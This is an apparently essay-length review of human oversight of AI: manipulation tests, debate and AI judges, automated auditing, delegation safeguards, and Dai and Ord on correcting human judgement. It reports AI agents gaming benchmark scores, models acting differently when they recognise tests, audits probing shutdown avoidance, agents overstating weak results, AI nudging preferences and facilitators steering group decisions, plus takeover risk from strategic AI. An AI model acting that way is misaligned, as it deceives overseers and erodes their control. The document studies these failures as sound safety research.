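A shield should ideally block manipulation and let good arguments through. Developers would need a settled account of good reasoning to separate the two in every case, and philosophers have not supplied one. This is why it is hard to say whether the chatbot that reminded a smoker of his daughter's age was manipulating him or giving him a good argument. Some narrower tests don't need such an account.

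A developer could test whether a method of persuasion works better for true conclusions than for false ones. Suppose an AI argues for the true answer to half of a set of settled questions and a false answer to the rest. Being convinced by it is some evidence that it is right if it moves people 12 points towards true answers and 3 points towards false ones, but no evidence if it moves them 12 points either way, however reasonable the conversation felt. Hackenburg and colleagues did not run this test, but their finding about inaccurate claims suggests that a rapid stream of claims might fail it. A method that passes on settled questions could still mislead people on open ones, such as whether an AI can suffer.

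Before talking to a system, an overseer can also write down what evidence would change her mind about releasing it and which influences she rejects, such as flattery. If she later approves the release for a reason she didn't list, colleagues who haven't talked to the system examine that reason. It may be a good one, since people can't foresee every argument, so the mismatch should delay the release rather than prevent it.

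Asking her afterwards whether the AI manipulated her would be much less useful. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, people called the flattering AI objective or fair about as often as they did the other one.

When a question has no known answer, the developer can still check for order effects, as with the committee of ethicists, by having half the reviewers read the best case against the AI's argument before the argument itself. Even if the two halves agree, the AI may have misled all the reviewers.

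## Whether aided people or AI judges make a better standard

A reviewer who stays independent of an AI also loses its help, which she may need when the work goes beyond her expertise. Researchers in scalable oversight look for ways to use that help while people still give the verdict. A more drastic option is to let another AI give the verdict, but then someone has to check how well it judges.

### Dividing cases by confidence

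In rater assistance, a person sees an AI's findings before deciding. Hybridisation has people and an AI judge separately, then uses the AI's verdict when the AI is confident and the people's verdict when it isn't. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested both methods on 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini. Raters from an online pool judged whether each sentence was accurate.

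The AI rater searched the web, selected evidence and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times on each sentence and took the most common verdict. The rater's confidence was the share of valid runs that gave that verdict.

| | All 1,918 sentences | The 280 with AI confidence of 62% or less |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 87.7% correct | 60.5% correct |
| Majority vote of unaided people | 80.6% | 71.3% |
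| AI where confident, people elsewhere | 89.3% | 71.3% |

People were less accurate than the AI overall but more accurate on the 280 sentences where its confidence was low. They got about 30 more of these right than the AI did, so using their answers for these sentences raised overall accuracy by 1.6 percentage points. The gain may be slightly smaller on new sentences, because the researchers chose the confidence threshold that worked best on the sentences they tested.

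This method does not catch the AI's confident mistakes. The figures imply that the AI made about 236 mistakes, about 125 of them in sentences that no person would have checked. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026), which studies an AI judge that passes on cases when it is unsure, concludes that confident errors are a reason not to let any automated judge decide something important alone.

### Help that makes people less reliable

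Jain and colleagues then gave people nine kinds of AI help with the low-confidence sentences. The table compares two of them with no help.

| What the raters saw | Accuracy when the AI's verdict was right | Accuracy when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and selected evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, plus the AI's reasoning and verdict | 86% | Significantly worse than with no help |

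Seeing the AI's reasoning and verdict helped people most when the AI was right and hurt them when it was wrong, so it produced no significant gain overall. Seeing only the evidence the AI had found raised average accuracy from 69.3% to 73.3%. The AI's search could turn up a useful page even when the AI drew the wrong conclusion from it. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes the danger of raters being "spoon-fed" an answer with a persuasive explanation and always deferring to it.

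When groups of raters with the evidence judged the low-confidence sentences and the AI judged the rest, overall accuracy reached 91.3%, up from 89.3%. Practice may explain part of this rise, because people could take part in more than one round. In a later round, unaided raters' average accuracy on the full set had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. Evidence no longer gave raters a detectable advantage, and showing them everything, including the AI's verdict and confidence, made them less accurate than giving them no help. A developer would therefore have to keep testing whether the help still works.

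People can also defer to an AI while doing their own research. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) gave 106 freelancers 48 two-choice questions on contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. Participants first gave a probability for each answer, then saw an explanation from GPT-4, which they knew was right most of the time but not always. They spent about 20 minutes researching each question online before giving a final probability. Half of the participants also got a list of research questions that GPT-4 had written to help people check its answer.

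Participants with the research questions were right 73% of the time, and those without them 74%. GPT-4 was right on 75% of the questions, so anyone who accepted all its answers would have done about as well without 16 hours of research.

On average, people trusted GPT-4's answer more after researching it, even when it was wrong, although their trust rose less for wrong answers than for right ones. Their comments suggest this was because several took finding nothing against the answer as evidence for it, though they might not have recognised a contradiction in an unfamiliar field. Experts who looked at the questions GPT-4 got wrong thought only 39% of its suggested research questions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

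A newer model than GPT-4 might give better guidance. But it would also be right more often, which would give people more reason to defer to it and make its remaining errors harder to notice.

Recchia and colleagues also re-examined an encouraging experiment from 2022, in which people who talked to a language model beat both unaided people and the model alone. On factual questions, people did best when they talked to the model least. They may have answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answers to the rest. If a woman knows 30% of the answers and the model is right on 75% of the others, she scores 82.5% this way. That beats the model, but she hasn't caught any of its mistakes outside what she already knew. If the questions are too hard for her to know any of the answers, she does no better than the model.

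These results fit a meta-analysis of 106 experiments, summarised by Recchia and colleagues, which found that people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. Working together usually helped when the person was better than the AI and hurt when the AI was better. Hybridisation avoids some of this loss by finding the cases where people are still better.

### Setting two AIs against each other

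An AI adviser that argues for one answer can hide the evidence against it. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reports that this caused many of the mistakes people made in an earlier experiment with single advisers. In debate, two AIs argue for opposite answers and a weaker judge decides which is right, so each AI has a reason to point out evidence the other leaves out. The method relies on the hope that it is harder to lie convincingly than to expose a lie.

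In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested debate on little-known scientific and technological developments. For example, judges had to decide whether US policy on supersonic aircraft in the 1970s restricted an existing market or only supported exploratory research. The researchers arranged for about half the judges to begin with a mistaken belief about the general topic. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then argued opposite sides, and each had three turns of up to 100 words.

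Human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. With a single adviser, it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. The debate group's rise is statistically significant, but that group started ten points lower, and its final accuracy was not much better than a coin toss. The two groups ended about nine points apart, which could be due to chance with about 100 people in each experiment.

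The comparison also favours debate more than a real-life one would, because the single adviser argued for the wrong answer half the time, while a good AI system is usually right. Recchia and colleagues knew of no public test in which human judges did better with any oversight method than with a leading AI model's own best answer.

Combining judges' verdicts helped more. When Carro and colleagues pooled people's verdicts and gave more weight to confident ones, the groups' accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debates to 65.3% after them. Letting people discuss the debate did not improve accuracy, which was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it.

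Debate was less dependable with AI judges. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but reduced the accuracy of Gemma, a much smaller model, from 72.3% to 47.5%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy also seemed to fall, though that could be chance. So a developer can't assume that debate will let a weaker AI supervise a stronger one.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes an earlier study of four oversight games. In that study, debate gave the overseer the best chance of success for a given gap in ability between overseer and system, but the overseer's chances fell in all four games as the system got stronger.

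A debate might still reduce a long argument to one disputed step that a person can check. Some mathematical versions of debate guarantee that a few human judgements are enough to catch a false claim. Bowkis and colleagues object that current methods break a problem into smaller questions and assume people can answer each one correctly. For example, a reviewer may have to decide how much an experiment on a small, deliberately flawed model reveals about a new system, and experts may disagree. Breaking up the problem is worthwhile if the smaller questions are easier than the original one, but Bowkis and colleagues say nobody knows how often this is true in safety research. Someone then has to combine the answers, which is difficult when they share assumptions.

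### AI systems as judges

Developers already let AI systems do much of the judging. In automated auditing, one AI puts the system under test in a difficult situation and tries to get it to misbehave, and another AI grades the conversation. The system might be running a shopping assistant on the dark web, or facing a shutdown that it could prevent by harming people. In *Alignment is not solved* (January 2026), Jan Leike, who works on alignment at Anthropic, called this "the best alignment metric we have to date", but also very imperfect.

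An automated auditor can hold far more conversations than people could read. Leike says models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google improved a lot in such audits during 2025. He thinks only a small part of this progress is due to models behaving better when they recognise a test. When Anthropic removed some training data that had made Claude Opus 4.5 more aware of tests, the model recognised tests less often and also misbehaved less.

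Leike is more worried about what happens once people can't understand what a system is doing. Today they can still read a transcript and see whether the AI judge graded it sensibly. Without that check, using the audit score would be like training towards a test that nobody can look at or fully trust. He also reports little progress on difficult fuzzy tasks, although Anthropic worked on them in 2025.

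A better score doesn't necessarily mean less danger. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) says that more capable models are also better aligned on several measures, but the improvement isn't keeping up with the rising stakes. If a new system misbehaves half as often but does ten times as much damage each time, the expected damage is five times as high.

### AI researchers with and without a scoreboard

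In August 2026, Anthropic published *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, by Chen, Wen and Kirchner. In the study, AI agents running Claude Opus 4.8 looked for training methods to correct ten faults in smaller models, including sycophancy and deception. Each method was scored on benchmarks, and the agents could try repeatedly. For comparison, 28 experienced safety researchers had up to eight hours to develop methods, and they submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the faults.

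The best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven. The agents took 6.4 hours on average to reach that point. The methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and the gains held up on larger models.

Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the people couldn't test and improve their ideas. The AI's score was also the best of roughly 150, so luck inflates it. If 150 methods each really removed 20% of a fault, and measurement error had a standard deviation of three percentage points, the highest score would typically be about 28%.

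People still decided what counted as success. The researchers looked at about 25 test questions and 25 model responses before accepting a benchmark. They also rejected methods that clearly damaged a model's general abilities, but this check could miss a drop of around ten points. Instruction-following scores fell in all ten main runs, but never by enough for a method to be rejected.

In another part of the study, Claude checked for cheating and found it in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%), mostly agents re-running the same method in the hope of a lucky score. The true rate may be higher, because the checker was the same model as the agents and might overlook the same tricks.

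The same model did much worse on research without a benchmark to aim for. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers. For each, it had six days, $3,000 for AI use, and computing power for experiments. The researchers who wrote those papers then graded its work as they would a submission to a leading conference.

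They gave one AI paper 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents had read the literature, fixed technical problems and run hundreds of experiments. But they gave up on promising ideas after small, weak tests, and presented the negative results as important findings. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol had much the same problems.

The human verdicts have weaknesses too. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. Blind review avoids these problems but is very inconsistent. In tests at the same conference, a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. Still, the reviewers in this study knew the subject unusually well, and their criticisms were severe and specific.

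The AI reviewers made many of the same criticisms. The agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision, though one outside AI tool did recommend accepting early drafts. Kirgis and colleagues point out that both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate. The results are therefore only weak evidence that AI can judge research better than it can do it. Testing whether the reviewers can tell good papers from bad ones would require some good papers, and somebody would have to decide which papers those were.

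### The regress argument

This difficulty leads to a general argument against replacing human judges:

1. Developers should trust an AI judge only after they have validated it.
2. To validate it, they need to compare its verdicts with correct ones.
3. The supposedly correct verdicts come from people, or from another judge that people validated.
4. On hard questions, people make systematic errors.
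5. The validation therefore inherits those errors, and can't show that the AI judge is better than people.

In *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026), experts label a set of answers, and developers treat an AI judge as calibrated once its F1 score against those labels is above 0.70. F1 combines the share of the judge's flags that match the experts' with the share of the experts' flags that the judge finds. If the experts and the judge each flag 100 answers, and 70 of those are the same, the judge's F1 is 0.70. The score doesn't measure who was right about the other 60 answers, 30 flagged only by the experts and 30 only by the judge. As with the hospital's pharmacist, a judge that catches what the experts miss gets a lower score.

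But the argument would also seem to rule out thermometers. Lukewarm water feels hot to a hand that has just been in cold water, and cold to one that has just been in hot water. People nonetheless built thermometers that are much more reliable than their hands. They marked where the liquid stood in melting ice and in boiling water, found that the readings were repeatable, and compared different thermometers. They still used their senses, but it is far easier to see that ice is melting than to judge the temperature of a bath by touch.

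Premise 3 therefore obscures the difference between doing a judge's task well and checking the judge well. People who are bad at the task can still check the judge with verdicts they are good at giving, so the errors in premise 4 needn't carry over. For example, researchers can deliberately put a fault into a model and see whether an AI auditor finds it. They know the right answer because they put the fault there, much as someone testing a thermometer in melting ice knows what it should read.

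Proof checkers are an even stronger counterexample. These programs test whether every step of a formal proof follows the rules, and they can confirm a proof that is too long for anybody to read. People don't have to judge the proof themselves, but they have to trust the rules and the program, and make sure that the formal statement means what they intended. A valid proof that a system never manipulates anyone would be of little use if it relied on a bad definition of manipulation.

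Real-world outcomes can also correct both people and AI, as when a hospital checks what happened to its patients.

| Question for an AI judge | Independent check | What people still have to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Is this proof valid? | A proof checker | Whether the formal statement means what they intended |
| Does this program work? | Running it on tests | Whether the tests cover what users need |
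| Will this event happen by next June? | Waiting until June | Whether the question is worth asking |
| Does this model have a hidden fault? | Trying the judge on models with planted faults | Whether real faults resemble the planted ones |
| Would a much more capable system stay safe if it had real power? | None that is safe to run | How far evidence from weaker systems applies |
| Does it matter morally if this system suffers? | None that anyone knows of | Almost everything |

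People can sometimes improve the answer key as well. When an AI judge's answer differs from the experts' answer, the experts can look again and may see that the judge was right. This works if they can recognise a good objection that they wouldn't have thought of themselves. It doesn't help when the judge and the experts make the same mistake, because the experts then have no prompt to look again.

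The regress argument is therefore wrong as a general rule, but it is strong for the last two questions in the table. Chen and colleagues deliberately chose the safer kind of task and warn that their results may not carry over to research that is hard to supervise. A good record on the first four questions would be some evidence about an AI's judgement on the last two, but it is hard to judge how much, and nobody can yet test that judgement directly.

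### Whether people are right by definition about their values

Human preferences may be one subject on which no outside check could overrule people. Jain and colleagues argue that people are "definitionally more accurate" than AI about these preferences.

This is true of what a person prefers now, but less clear for predictions of what they will think later. The woman writing to her sister may be the best judge of which draft she prefers, but her sister may be better at predicting which one she will regret sending, and an AI that has seen thousands of similar letters might be better still. Facts about people's values come from people, but each person isn't necessarily the best at describing their own.

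A critic who discussed the claim with the researchers made a more radical objection. A committee that reviews an AI's proposals is a physical system, so a good enough AI could predict its decision. If the prediction is accurate, the meeting is unnecessary, and holding it might even be dangerous, because the AI could manipulate the members. He also doubted that "accuracy" is the right aim, since people's conclusions depend on what they happen to read and how somebody frames an argument. He would rather have AI learn an account of human values that allows for inconsistency and disagreement.

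One of the researchers replied that people would still have to check whether the AI had learned the right account and whether its predictions were accurate. This is the regress argument again, but here developers can check directly, by having the AI write down its prediction before the meeting and comparing it with what the meeting decides. After enough correct predictions, they could reasonably hold fewer meetings.

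The committee would be unwise to stop meeting altogether, even with a very accurate predictor. Suppose an AI considers 1,000 drastic proposals, of which the committee would approve five. The predictor correctly identifies all five, but wrongly predicts approval for 1% of the other 995, or about ten. Although the predictor is right 99% of the time, the committee would reject about two-thirds of the proposals it marks as approved. If the AI searches for the proposal with the highest predicted approval, it will tend to find the predictor's mistakes. The committee therefore needs to meet to review the drastic proposals that the AI selects, not just a random sample of easy ones.

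Being able to predict a decision also doesn't give an AI the right to make it. Even if a forecast were always correct, an election would still be necessary, because voting gives the winner authority as well as showing what voters want. People may care about deciding for themselves, and an AI that served their values would have to take this into account. Most people would probably be happy to let an AI make minor decisions for them.

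The critic is right that a prediction of what the committee would decide without interference could be a better guide than the verdict of a committee the AI has already misled. But the developer can check that prediction only with people the AI hasn't influenced, so those people become more valuable as the predictor improves.

### Why it is tolerably safe to rely on people

Even if an AI judges as well as a person, it may not be as safe to put in charge. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, adapted from a document for Anthropic staff, compares what Claude 3 Opus and an average person would each want after ideal reflection, and calls the choice between them close. That is striking praise for the model, but it doesn't show that the model is safe to put in charge of the world, because nobody gives an average person that much power.

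People can safely delegate work to one another partly because there are safeguards around it. A bank clerk, for example, can approve only small loans. Her colleagues have different weaknesses and may report her if she steals. She can lose her job or go to prison, and auditors, courts and journalists may find out what her manager missed. Her good character also matters, but the bank doesn't have to rely on it alone.

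Replacing clerks with copies of an AI removes some of this protection. If a bank has 1,000 clerks, each with an independent 1% chance of obeying an order to falsify records, ten would obey on average, and the chance that 500 or more would obey is practically zero. If the bank replaces them with 1,000 copies of a model that has a 1% chance of obeying, and all the copies respond alike, the average is still ten, but there is a 1% chance that all 1,000 obey. Comparing only the averages would not reveal this difference in risk.

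Copies of one model are more likely than people to make the same mistakes, although they won't always act alike because they may see different information. A commenter on *Alignment is not solved* argues that science is trustworthy because different groups make different mistakes and criticise one another, not because individual scientists have excellent judgement. If one model did most of the research, there would be few independent critics to notice its errors.

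Carro and colleagues found some evidence for this in panels of seven AI judges. They instructed some judges to start with a true belief about the topic and others with a false one. In panels made up of copies of Claude Sonnet 4, judges in the minority gave up a correct answer after discussion 16.5% of the time and a wrong one 8.6%. In panels that mixed models from different companies, minority judges gave up a correct answer 11.1% of the time and a wrong one 27.8%. Discussion raised the mixed panels' accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% but didn't improve the accuracy of the panels of copies. The judges in the mixed panels were also given different invented backgrounds, so the choice of models may not explain the whole difference.

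Developers can rebuild some of the missing protection. They can give each copy access to only a few records, keep logs that it can't change, use another company's model to check its work and require a person's signature for large loans. The deterrent effect of the law is harder to replace, because the threat of prison works on people who value their freedom and may not deter an AI. Courts can still punish the company, which gives it a reason to be careful.

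AI also has advantages that people lack. A bank can test a model on the same temptation 10,000 times before using it, and can correct every copy at once if it finds a fault. So a fair test would compare the AI under the safeguards the bank has actually built with clerks under the safeguards they already have. An AI that makes fewer mistakes than a clerk could still be more dangerous if the bank removed the loan limits and dismissed the auditors when it introduced the AI.

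## What follows for efforts to improve human agency

Efforts to improve human agency, meaning people's ability to form their own aims, judge well and shape what happens, face a dilemma. Unreliable people may do more harm with more power, but if AI sidelines them, nobody is left to correct the AI. For example, if a bank gives more power to auditors who judge badly, they may overrule its AI when it is right, but if the bank dismisses its auditors, nobody will notice when the AI starts to approve bad loans.

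### How an obedient AI can narrow people's choices

*Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* (Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew, 2023) argues that people could lose control of the future even to AI that does what they intend. People's intentions depend partly on what they see and hear. An AI that seeks their approval can therefore win it by solving their problems or by nudging them towards wanting things that are easier to provide, and nudging may be easier when the problem is hard.

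People might not notice when they lack control, because they can still feel in control. According to one leading theory, the brain determines whether it caused an event by comparing what it expected with what happened. This comparison can tell a woman whether she moved her own arm, but not whether somebody else gave her the goal she was pursuing.

Mitelut and colleagues illustrate the danger with a simulated person who repeatedly chooses among four options with the same average reward. At each of 10,000 steps, random influences change how much she values each option, but she keeps choosing all four. The researchers add an AI that recommends the option it estimates she values most, and each recommendation makes her value that option slightly more. This increase is 1/200 the size of the random influences, yet she ends up getting all her reward from a single option.

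Such a weak nudge matters because it keeps pushing in the same direction. Random pushes of size 1 partly cancel out, so 10,000 of them typically add up to about 100, the square root of 10,000. Nudges of size 1/200 towards the same option add up to 50 over 10,000 steps. The two totals would be equal after 40,000 steps, and after that the nudges would outweigh the random pushes.

The simulation shows that this kind of feedback can remove options, but it includes nothing to counteract that effect. A real person may get bored, or have friends who use a different system.

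As a remedy, Mitelut and colleagues want AI systems to assess an action's effect on agency separately from its other benefits. They define a person's agency, F, as the total value of the worthwhile goals open to her, taking into account how able she is to achieve each one:

```
F = f(g1) + f(g2) + ... + f(gk)
```

Suppose a woman could become a musician, a teacher or a nurse, and these goals are worth 5, 3 and 2, for a total of 10. An AI's plan would raise music to 9 but rule out teaching, reducing its value to 0. The total would rise to 11, so the plan would look like an improvement. To avoid this, the researchers multiply the new value of any goal that gets worse by a penalty factor. But multiplying teaching's 0 by the factor still gives 0, so the total stays at 11. Subtracting the lost 3 points a second time would give 8 and correctly count the plan as a loss of agency.

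That repair is easy, but somebody also has to decide which goals are worthwhile. Mitelut and colleagues would increasingly leave such evaluations to AI, because people can't predict how a superhuman system's actions will affect everyone's future options. They admit that calculating these effects fully may be impossible, and suggest checking actions against the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. This is a sensible minimum, but an AI could mismeasure people's agency, and people who still felt in control might not object.

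### More power and better judgement

Some people think humans already have too much control. One critic of efforts to increase human agency says that humans aren't fit to run the world and there is no reason to think they ever will be. A parent who keeps a child away from broken glass can expect the child to grow up, because children normally do, but nobody has similar experience of adults in general becoming wise. The critic credits better behaviour mostly to material comfort and to institutions, which often work by restricting what individuals can do. On this view, a benevolent AI should stay in charge permanently.

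The best reply is that nobody has a benevolent AI to put in charge. If people are too unreliable to run the world themselves, they may also be too unreliable to build something to run it for them. This reply gets stronger the harder it is to align AI. It is also compatible with delegating the decisions people make badly and keeping the ones for which they have no trustworthy substitute.

Giving people more power is different from improving their judgement, though both sides sometimes treat the two as if they came together. An AI that carries out any order gives a head of state more power but doesn't improve her judgement. A tool that shows her the best objection to her plan may improve her judgement without letting her do anything new.

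The kind of power human reviewers have also matters. Suppose an AI proposes 90 good projects and 10 disastrous ones, and the reviewers can only veto them. They block seven of the disastrous projects and 20 of the good ones. Most of their vetoes are wrong, but the reviewers are still worth having if preventing one disaster is worth losing three good projects. If the same people could order the AI to carry out projects of their own, their mistakes could cause disasters. Giving unreliable people a veto is therefore safer than letting them give orders, except when doing nothing is dangerous.

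### Dai's Long Self-Correction

Dai wants people to improve their judgement before they acquire much more power. *The Long (Self-)Correction* proposes a long process of repairing human flaws, which Dai says may or may not succeed.

Dai thinks the idea of an AI pause leaves open its length and purpose. If the purpose is only to make later AI safer, the pause does nothing about the flaws of the people who will build and direct that AI. A commenter defends the vagueness because people disagree about the long-term solution, but any solution would need time. Dai accepts the point and says he doesn't want to replace the term "AI pause" where it fits.

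His proposal is closer to the Long Reflection from Ord's *The Precipice*, in which humanity would first make itself safe from catastrophe and then think for a long time before doing anything irreversible. Dai objects that the name suggests people mainly lack time to think. If that were the only problem, an aligned AI could solve it by helping them think or by thinking for them. But people who reason mainly to win status might keep doing so even if they had an extra thousand years.

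Dai wants human flaws corrected before anyone builds superintelligent AI because he thinks people are too flawed to attempt it safely. If they built it first and asked it to correct them, they would be relying on a system that reflected their uncorrected judgement.

He hopes for success because humanity has made progress in the past, though he calls that progress mysterious. He would preserve the conditions in which it happened and prevent anyone from gaining the power to derail it permanently. This is a reasonable way to treat a valuable process that nobody understands, but it is hard to know which conditions to preserve without knowing the cause. Protecting open debate makes sense if debate was the cause, but if the cause was growing wealth, a halt that made everyone poorer could end the progress.

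It is also unclear when the correction would be finished. One commenter asked how anybody would know that humans were safe, suspected that the answer was "never", and called this a non-starter. Dai's endpoint is when people can "rightly justify reshaping the universe according to our volition". People could start working towards that aim without a test, but they would need one to know whether they had reached it.

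People would accept a long wait more easily if life during it were good. Another commenter suggests that supporters of a pause should describe a level of technology at which people would be content to stop. For example, governments might restrict new frontier systems in 2031 but keep using existing ones to cure cancer and raise living standards everywhere to the level of the American middle class.

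### Ord's reply

Ord replies that the two proposals are parts of the same thing. He sees Dai's list of flaws as a guide to what people would have to fix during a Long Reflection. He would also include scientific work on what humanity can achieve and what each route would require it to give up, especially where a step is irreversible.

Ord expects this process to continue the messy mixture of philosophy, politics, civil society and religion that has already improved people's morals, rather than be run by a committee of philosophers. He thinks people could do somewhat better than they have so far, but he is wary of a formal structure because it might get stuck.

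He proposes dealing with current emergencies first, then building good defences against new ones, and then thinking, ideally for thousands of years. He has calculated an upper limit of millions of years, after which humanity would start to lose an appreciable fraction of its future to the delay.

Like Dai, Ord would wait to build superintelligence, since people don't have to accept the risk. He says they could develop narrower, safer tools to help them think, such as Wikipedia and theorem provers. He would have them delay a radical step, such as superintelligence or spreading through the galaxy, until they were sure its risk was low, found a low-risk version or learned the risk was unavoidable. Ord rejects the economist Robin Hanson's description of this as a ban on all new technology.

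Dai and Ord disagree about whether security can come first. Dai thinks humanity can't be secure until the correction is largely complete. Even if people removed every other danger, their own flaws could lead them to settle permanently on the wrong values or overconfidently end the process early. Ord accepts that such traps may exist, but expects them to develop slowly enough for people to notice and avoid. He also calls his two-stage order a simplification.

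Ord points out that philosophy has made progress for three thousand years without a formal structure. But for nearly all of that time, nobody had the technology to make a mistake permanent, so that progress is weak evidence about the traps that worry Dai.

Because the process is so long, even a small risk matters. If something has a 1% chance of permanently derailing it each century, the chance of getting through 3,000 years is 74%, and through 10,000 years it is 37%. For a 90% chance of lasting a million years, the risk would have to fall to about 1 in 100,000 per century. This supports Ord's view that security is urgent. It also supports Dai's view that security has to include protection against human error, because good defences against engineered diseases won't stop people from choosing a bad future. People may therefore have to work on security and on their own flaws together, with progress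 on each making the other easier.

### Ways to improve judgement

Dai expects the flaws on his list to be hard to fix, but people have proposed several remedies that might at least help.

| Remedy | How it is supposed to work | Main way it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Raising human intelligence | More brilliant people solve the hard problems | They also speed up dangerous technology |
| AI tools for groups | People understand one another's reasons and forecast better | The tool steers the group |
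| AI that is good at strategy | It sees the danger and helps people to stop | A misaligned system uses the skill to take over |
| Better institutions | Good rules make up for individual flaws | The rules favour whoever is best at winning approval |
| Limiting how hard anyone pursues one set of values | Mistakes stay small enough to correct | Less cautious rivals gain an advantage |

Dai argued in 2004 for looking into intelligence enhancement as an alternative to racing to build a safe AI. A later version of the idea was to use embryo selection or cloning to produce many more people of exceptional ability, and to delay AI until they grew up. This would take decades, and intelligence may be only loosely related to making good decisions about AI. One critic points out that today's geniuses mostly don't work on AI safety and have probably done more to advance dangerous AI than safe AI.

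If enhancement speeds up all research equally, it doesn't change the order in which discoveries arrive. Suppose dangerous AI is 10 years away and a reliable way to control it is 20 years away. Doubling the speed of all research cuts these to 5 and 10 years, so dangerous AI still comes first. Enhancement would help if very intelligent people were also much more cautious, but the critic sees little sign of this. Selecting embryos for better judgement as well would need science that doesn't yet exist, and parents might prefer other traits.

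AI tools could arrive much sooner, and researchers have started to test them on groups. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, Li, Qian and colleagues (2026) put 1,173 people into groups of three to discuss a US policy, such as police use of live facial recognition. Before the discussion, some participants spent seven minutes with a chatbot that asked about their reasons, their assumptions and how an opponent might think. Others answered similar questions alone or watched an unrelated video.

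An AI judge then scored the discussions for qualities such as well-supported arguments and respect for counterarguments. Groups that had used the chatbot scored 0.31 standard deviations higher than the video groups and 0.27 higher than groups that had reflected alone. If scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen chatbot group would outscore a video group about 59% of the time, compared with 50% if the chatbot had no effect. The improvement came from groups whose members disagreed about the policy.

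This is encouraging, but a better discussion doesn't always lead to a better decision. The same model, a version of Google's Gemma 4, also served as both chatbot and judge. Participants may have picked up ways of arguing that the judge tended to score highly, although its scores agreed well with those of another model and with human ratings of 108 messages. Opinions changed after the reflection in the chatbot groups, but after the discussion in the other groups. Even a chatbot instructed to be neutral may therefore influence people before they hear from one another.

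An AI that joins the discussion may steer it more directly. *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments in which 879 people, in groups of three, decided how to divide real donations among charities. The second experiment, with 675 people, compared discussions led by an AI with discussions with no leader. The AI didn't significantly increase agreement, but participants preferred having it. Many said it made the discussion more inclusive, although participation didn't become more equal.

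The AI also changed some charities' shares by up to 5.5 percentage points, and participants reported greater trust under the same conditions. The analysis of these shifts was exploratory, so chance may explain some of them. Still, the experiment suggests that people's trust in a process doesn't reliably indicate whether an AI is steering it.

An earlier system, the Habermas Machine, gave better results. It turns people's written opinions into a statement the group might support. According to *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026), the system outperformed human mediators in a 2024 study and left groups less divided. But it gave minority views too much weight when it revised its statements after criticism.

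Such tools can go only as far as people's time allows. *Habermolt* (2026) notes that an AI mediator can combine the opinions of thousands of people, but that they still have to read, write and come back as the discussion develops. It proposes AI representatives that deliberate on people's behalf. This saves attention, but people may then get less practice at judging, and they still need to check what their representatives do.

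### Forecasting help and AI strategists

Some evidence also suggests that AI helps people forecast. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) describes a preregistered study in which an AI assistant improved people's accuracy even when its instructions made it overconfident. The study couldn't establish why. People may have gained useful information, or the conversation may simply have made them think again.

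AI forecasters can also improve one another's forecasts. In *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds* (2025), accuracy rose significantly when three different models reviewed one another's forecasts, but not when three copies of one model did. Giving the models extra information had no effect on accuracy. Discussion had also helped panels of different AI judges, but not panels of copies.

These tools are still far from being able to guide strategic decisions. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes a system that answers only yes-or-no questions about whether something will happen by a given date. A company deciding whether to pause needs to know what its rivals would do in either case. The system would need significant further work to answer such conditional questions.

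In February 2026, Dai suggested developing AI that is good at high-level strategy. Such a system might realise that building much more powerful successors is too dangerous, and help people agree to stop. He thinks strategy may be easier to teach than philosophy, because its aim is clearer and AI systems can build on skills learned from smaller planning tasks.

He also warns that the plan could backfire if the system isn't aligned, since a better strategist would be better at taking over. Developers might also train away its warnings if they found them inconvenient. Tools that strengthen a group's own strategic thinking seem safer because people still make the decision, though the charity experiment shows that a tool can influence what they decide.

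### The wrong abilities first

AI tools could make matters worse if they improve engineering faster than they improve judgement. This is a serious possibility, because AI agents have done much better on research with a clear score than on open-ended questions. Suppose superintelligence is 10 years away and people need 8 years to work out a safe policy for it. If tools make engineering five times faster and policy work twice as fast, superintelligence arrives in 2 years but the policy takes 4.

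Some strategists would leave many hard questions until AI can help answer them. This makes sense for questions that can wait, but the help may come too late, or the AI may be poor at strategy. If there is a 90% chance that AI will do the work in time, doing it now is worth about a tenth as much as it would otherwise be, which may still be a lot if the question is important enough.

### Whether coordination is the real bottleneck

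A commenter on *The Long (Self-)Correction* thinks poor coordination is a more urgent problem than poor philosophy, because without coordination people can't contain the risks of AI or carry out a long correction. The commenter calls this a political problem and cites climate change as a long-term danger that people have failed to act on together.

Better judgement would be enough in some cases. Suppose two AI companies each gain 10 if both pause and 4 if both race. If only one pauses, it gets 0 and the other gets 7. Each company would rather pause if it trusts the other to do so, because 10 is better than 7. Reliable advice that both companies trusted could therefore lead them both to pause.

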